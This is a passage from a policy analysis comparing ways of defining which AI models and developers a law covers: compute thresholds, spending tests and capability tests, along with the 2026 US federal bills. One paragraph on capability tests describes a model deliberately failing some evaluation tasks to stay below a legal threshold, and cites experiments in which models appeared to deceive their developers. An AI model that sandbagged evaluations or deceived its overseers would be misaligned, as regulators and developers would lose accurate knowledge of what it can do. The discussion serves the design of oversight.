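Some company-level risks involve no particular model. A foreign state could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that a laboratory relies on for safety. Models that may pose little risk alone could also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The comparison with banking also concerns company-level risk. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually stays as safe as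 it was.

These examples support duties that apply to a whole company, but those duties don't require a spending test. SB 53 already selects companies by the size of a single training run and protects whistleblowers throughout each company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a hybrid like this could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold. The choice between a spending test and a training-run test therefore depends on which more reliably identifies the right companies.

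Their evidence against training compute is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. They also raise a problem that automated research will make more common. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model counts because of its origin, and then whether the models it helps to design count too. A spending test avoids both questions because it covers the company throughout.

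Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover OpenAI and Anthropic even if they kept every training run below 10^26, because each spends several times $1 billion on research compute alone. Both would know in January that they were covered, before starting most of the year's runs.

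Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It is plausible that the list of companies would need few updates, but less plausible that the dollar figure would. Anthropic already spends far more than $1 billion on compute in a single quarter, so a threshold of $1 billion a year could soon be far below the cost of frontier work.

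### Small firms, conglomerates and affiliates

A spending test misses a dangerous model from a small developer. Z.ai and MiniMax probably each spent well under $1 billion in the periods they disclosed, even counting salaries as well as research compute. A firm that distils someone else's model can spend far less.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to this objection that the largest developers will still pose risks of their own, such as new kinds of deception that emerge during training, so a developer test will be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This is a fair defence of the developer test, but some other rule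 has to cover dangerous models behind the frontier.

AI spending is hard to define for conglomerates. Meta uses much of its computing power to choose posts and advertisements. The sample definition counts only work on general-purpose models, so Meta would have to separate its spending on those models from its spending on choosing posts and advertisements, though the two may share chips and staff. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act uses a wider definition that counts spending on the development, training, security or evaluation of any artificial intelligence. A carmaker that spent $1 billion on driver assistance would meet it. The carmaker stays outside the bill only because the bill also requires a training run above 10^26. Legislators who dropped the compute test would therefore need a narrower definition of spending.

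Whether a company meets a spending threshold can also depend on how it accounts for chip purchases. A company that buys $6 billion of chips and uses them for five years could report $6 billion in the first year or $1.2 billion in each of the five years. Under the first method, it might fall below an annual threshold in the second year even though its research continued unchanged. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by adding up three years of spending, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

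A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries. If three subsidiaries spend $500 million each, none crosses a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the common-control tests of banking law. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious.

The FRONTIER Act combines the spending of affiliates, but its July text defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary". A literal reading excludes subsidiaries that the parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting error and would be easy to fix. Deals between independent companies are harder to handle. If a cloud company gives a laboratory $800 million of computing time in return for a minority stake, the laboratory may record little spending, and the two companies are not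 under common control. A law could address this by valuing all computing at market prices.

### What a capability test can and cannot establish

A capability test tracks the risk most closely because it measures the ability that worries legislators. A law could, for example, cover any model that completes more than half of a set of realistic network attacks without help, whether it got this ability from a huge training run, reinforcement learning or a teacher model. The law would leave out large but mediocre models, which a compute threshold covers.

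The main drawback of such a test is that a developer can run it only on a model that already exists. Developers can test checkpoints, the versions saved during training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until it ends. Faster hardware also allows more training between tests. At 40% utilisation, a site the size of Colossus 2 performs about 3.6 × 10^26 operations a week, so a developer that tested weekly could exceed three times California's threshold between tests.

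*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict from a training run's inputs how large an advance it will bring, and so prepare for it. Legislators would lose this advantage if they defined the frontier by tested capability, because a test measures an advance only after it has happened. Regulators could extrapolate from the scores of earlier models, but OpenAI's sudden improvement in pre-training in 2026 shows how quickly such a trend can break.

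A capability test also depends on the quality of its tasks, and Bommasani and colleagues note that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. Even well-chosen tasks leave some statistical error. If the law covered models that solve more than 50 of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55% would score 50 or lower, and so avoid coverage, about 18% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and the same cut-off of one half, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time, but realistic attacks are expensive to build and check. The law would also have to fix the number of attempts, since a model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can be likely to succeed at least once in many.

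Adding more tasks doesn't help if a model performs differently when someone is testing it. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those, it scores 45% and stays below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals, though researchers disagree about how well these predict behaviour outside the laboratory. An evaluator could train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which should make deliberate failure harder to keep up, but this requires much more access than questioning a finished product. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

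Capability triggers can also discourage testing. If a law applies to a company once it discovers a dangerous ability in its model, the company can avoid the law by not testing for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about frontier models. Legislators can remove the incentive by requiring tests, but they then need another criterion for deciding who must run them.

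### Coverage in the federal proposals of 2026

Governments don't agree on what to call the most advanced models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that "dual-use foundation models", the term in Biden's executive order, is not synonymous with the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Both terms refer to danger, although both definitions relied on compute. The American measures of 2026 vary even more in what they count.

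President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a capability test and no compute figure. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision during a model's development. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

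This test closely tracks the risk of hacking, but it would miss a model that was poor at hacking and could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't work out their own status and outsiders can't check the result. The system may also be less voluntary than its text suggests. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

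The July text of the FRONTIER Act starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations and adds revenue and spending tests for the higher tiers. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would review these figures at least every two years. The official would have to set them to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking better algorithms into account. But the bill allows the official only to raise the figures. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the official could not lower the compute threshold to include it.

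The same compute threshold limits the bill's emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could issue a final order suspending the development, release or internal use of a frontier model for 90 days at a time if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would not cover an equally dangerous model below the 10^26 threshold.

A summary of Trahan's revised version appeared on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The July definitions were therefore still the latest full set at that point. The revision would keep stronger state laws in place and, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards.

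The AI Kill Switch Act defines coverage only by training cost and revenue. Training must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 operations on H100s, so the cost test is slightly broader than California's threshold. The revenue test is much narrower. Unless successive versions count as one system, a new model has no revenue from the previous year and can't be covered when it comes out. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in a test of an unreleased model.

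The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the act's target as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. These criteria can cover different models, since a small distilled model may be dangerous without being especially advanced. A clear definition matters more in a licensing law than in a reporting law, because a company that wrongly thinks it is exempt would release a model illegally, which is a more serious mistake than filing a report late.

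The SAFE AI Act would combine tests of models with possible limits on how companies build them. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and promised in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would adapt as the technology changes. A discussion draft, available by December 4, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the centre to be the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

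Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills but give no compute or spending line for either. Unlike a threshold, the SAFE AI draft's limits on growth could restrict a company's next step wherever it starts. If regulators let a company increase its training compute by 50% a year while its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold annually. Even with a complete freeze on hardware, it would triple. A limit on capabilities would include the gain from better methods, but it would depend on all the tests described above. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, and at the same rate of improvement, efficiency would rise about fivefold in that time.

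### Five measures compared

When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, the law requires it to consider three criteria: how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, still lists the choice of companies among the design decisions for California. A measure could meet all three criteria but select the wrong companies, so the table adds a fourth, closeness to the risk.

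| Measure | Early determination | Simplicity | Outside verification | Closeness to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-level compute | Before training, from a forecast | Simple formula, disputed counting rules | Cloud records give an upper limit; outside estimates can be off by a factor of two or more | Loose, and weaker as methods improve |
| Cluster speed | Months before the chips work | Simple once the law fixes precision and networking | Good for large single sites | Very loose: shows what someone could train |
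| Compute capacity | Months to years ahead | Hard to divide between owners and tenants | Fair for the total, poor for how a company uses it | Loose for models, fair for the scale of a laboratory's research |
| Developer size | At the start of the year | Needs rules on affiliates and AI spending | Good where auditors check the accounts | Fair for company-wide risks, poor for small firms' models |
| Tested capability | During or after training | Needs agreed tasks, tools and numbers of attempts | Needs access to the model | Closest, if the tests are sound |

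The ratings are judgements, and some depend on how a law is drafted. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* calls compute relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, but that holds mainly for models far from a threshold.

Among these measures, developer size is the best basis for deciding which companies should report regularly. It can be determined early from records that auditors already examine, and it covers research that produces no large model. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because a company's wealth does not determine whether its models are dangerous. Capability tests are much better suited to that decision.

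### What a combination would cover

Four hypothetical developers show how the tests can complement each other. The developer test here uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure of $1 billion a year.

| Developer | Run above 10^26 | Spending above $1 billion | Tests show a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: spends $6 billion, keeps all runs below 10^26, newest model still in training | No | Yes | Not yet |
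| New laboratory: spends $600 million, halfway through a run of 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Start-up: spends $40 million, has distilled a model with 8 × 10^24 operations that can attack networks | No | No | Yes |
| Software company: spends $300 million, has trained one ordinary model with 1.5 × 10^25 | No | No | No |

A law that covered any developer meeting at least one of the tests would include both laboratories and the start-up, but not the software company. Each test alone would cover only one of the four. A requirement to report clusters could also cover a company that has built a large site but has not trained a model.

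Most existing laws instead require a developer to meet both criteria. California's heavier duties apply to developers with a large training run and high revenue, and the AI Kill Switch Act applies to those with high training costs and high revenue. Requiring both conditions captures fewer developers that shouldn't be covered, but a developer is exempt if it fails either one. All four developers in the table would be exempt from a rule that required both a run above 10^26 operations and $1 billion in spending.

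Requiring only one condition also has a drawback, because the law then covers everything that any of the tests covers by mistake. Legislators can limit the harm by attaching different duties to each test. High spending could trigger compulsory testing and regular reports on research, and a large planned training run could require advance notice. Only a dangerous test result would require stronger safeguards or a delay in release. A carmaker covered because of its spending would then have to file reports and run tests, but would not need permission to sell a harmless AI model.

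This arrangement also removes the incentive for large developers to avoid testing, because their spending would oblige them to test regardless of the results they expected. The start-up remains the hardest case because the law would cover it only if somebody tested its model, and neither its spending nor its training run would require a test. A government laboratory could test models after release, but if the start-up had published its model's parameters, nobody could recall the copies. Requiring tests for every model above 10^25 operations would find some dangerous models earlier, but it would miss the start-up's model.
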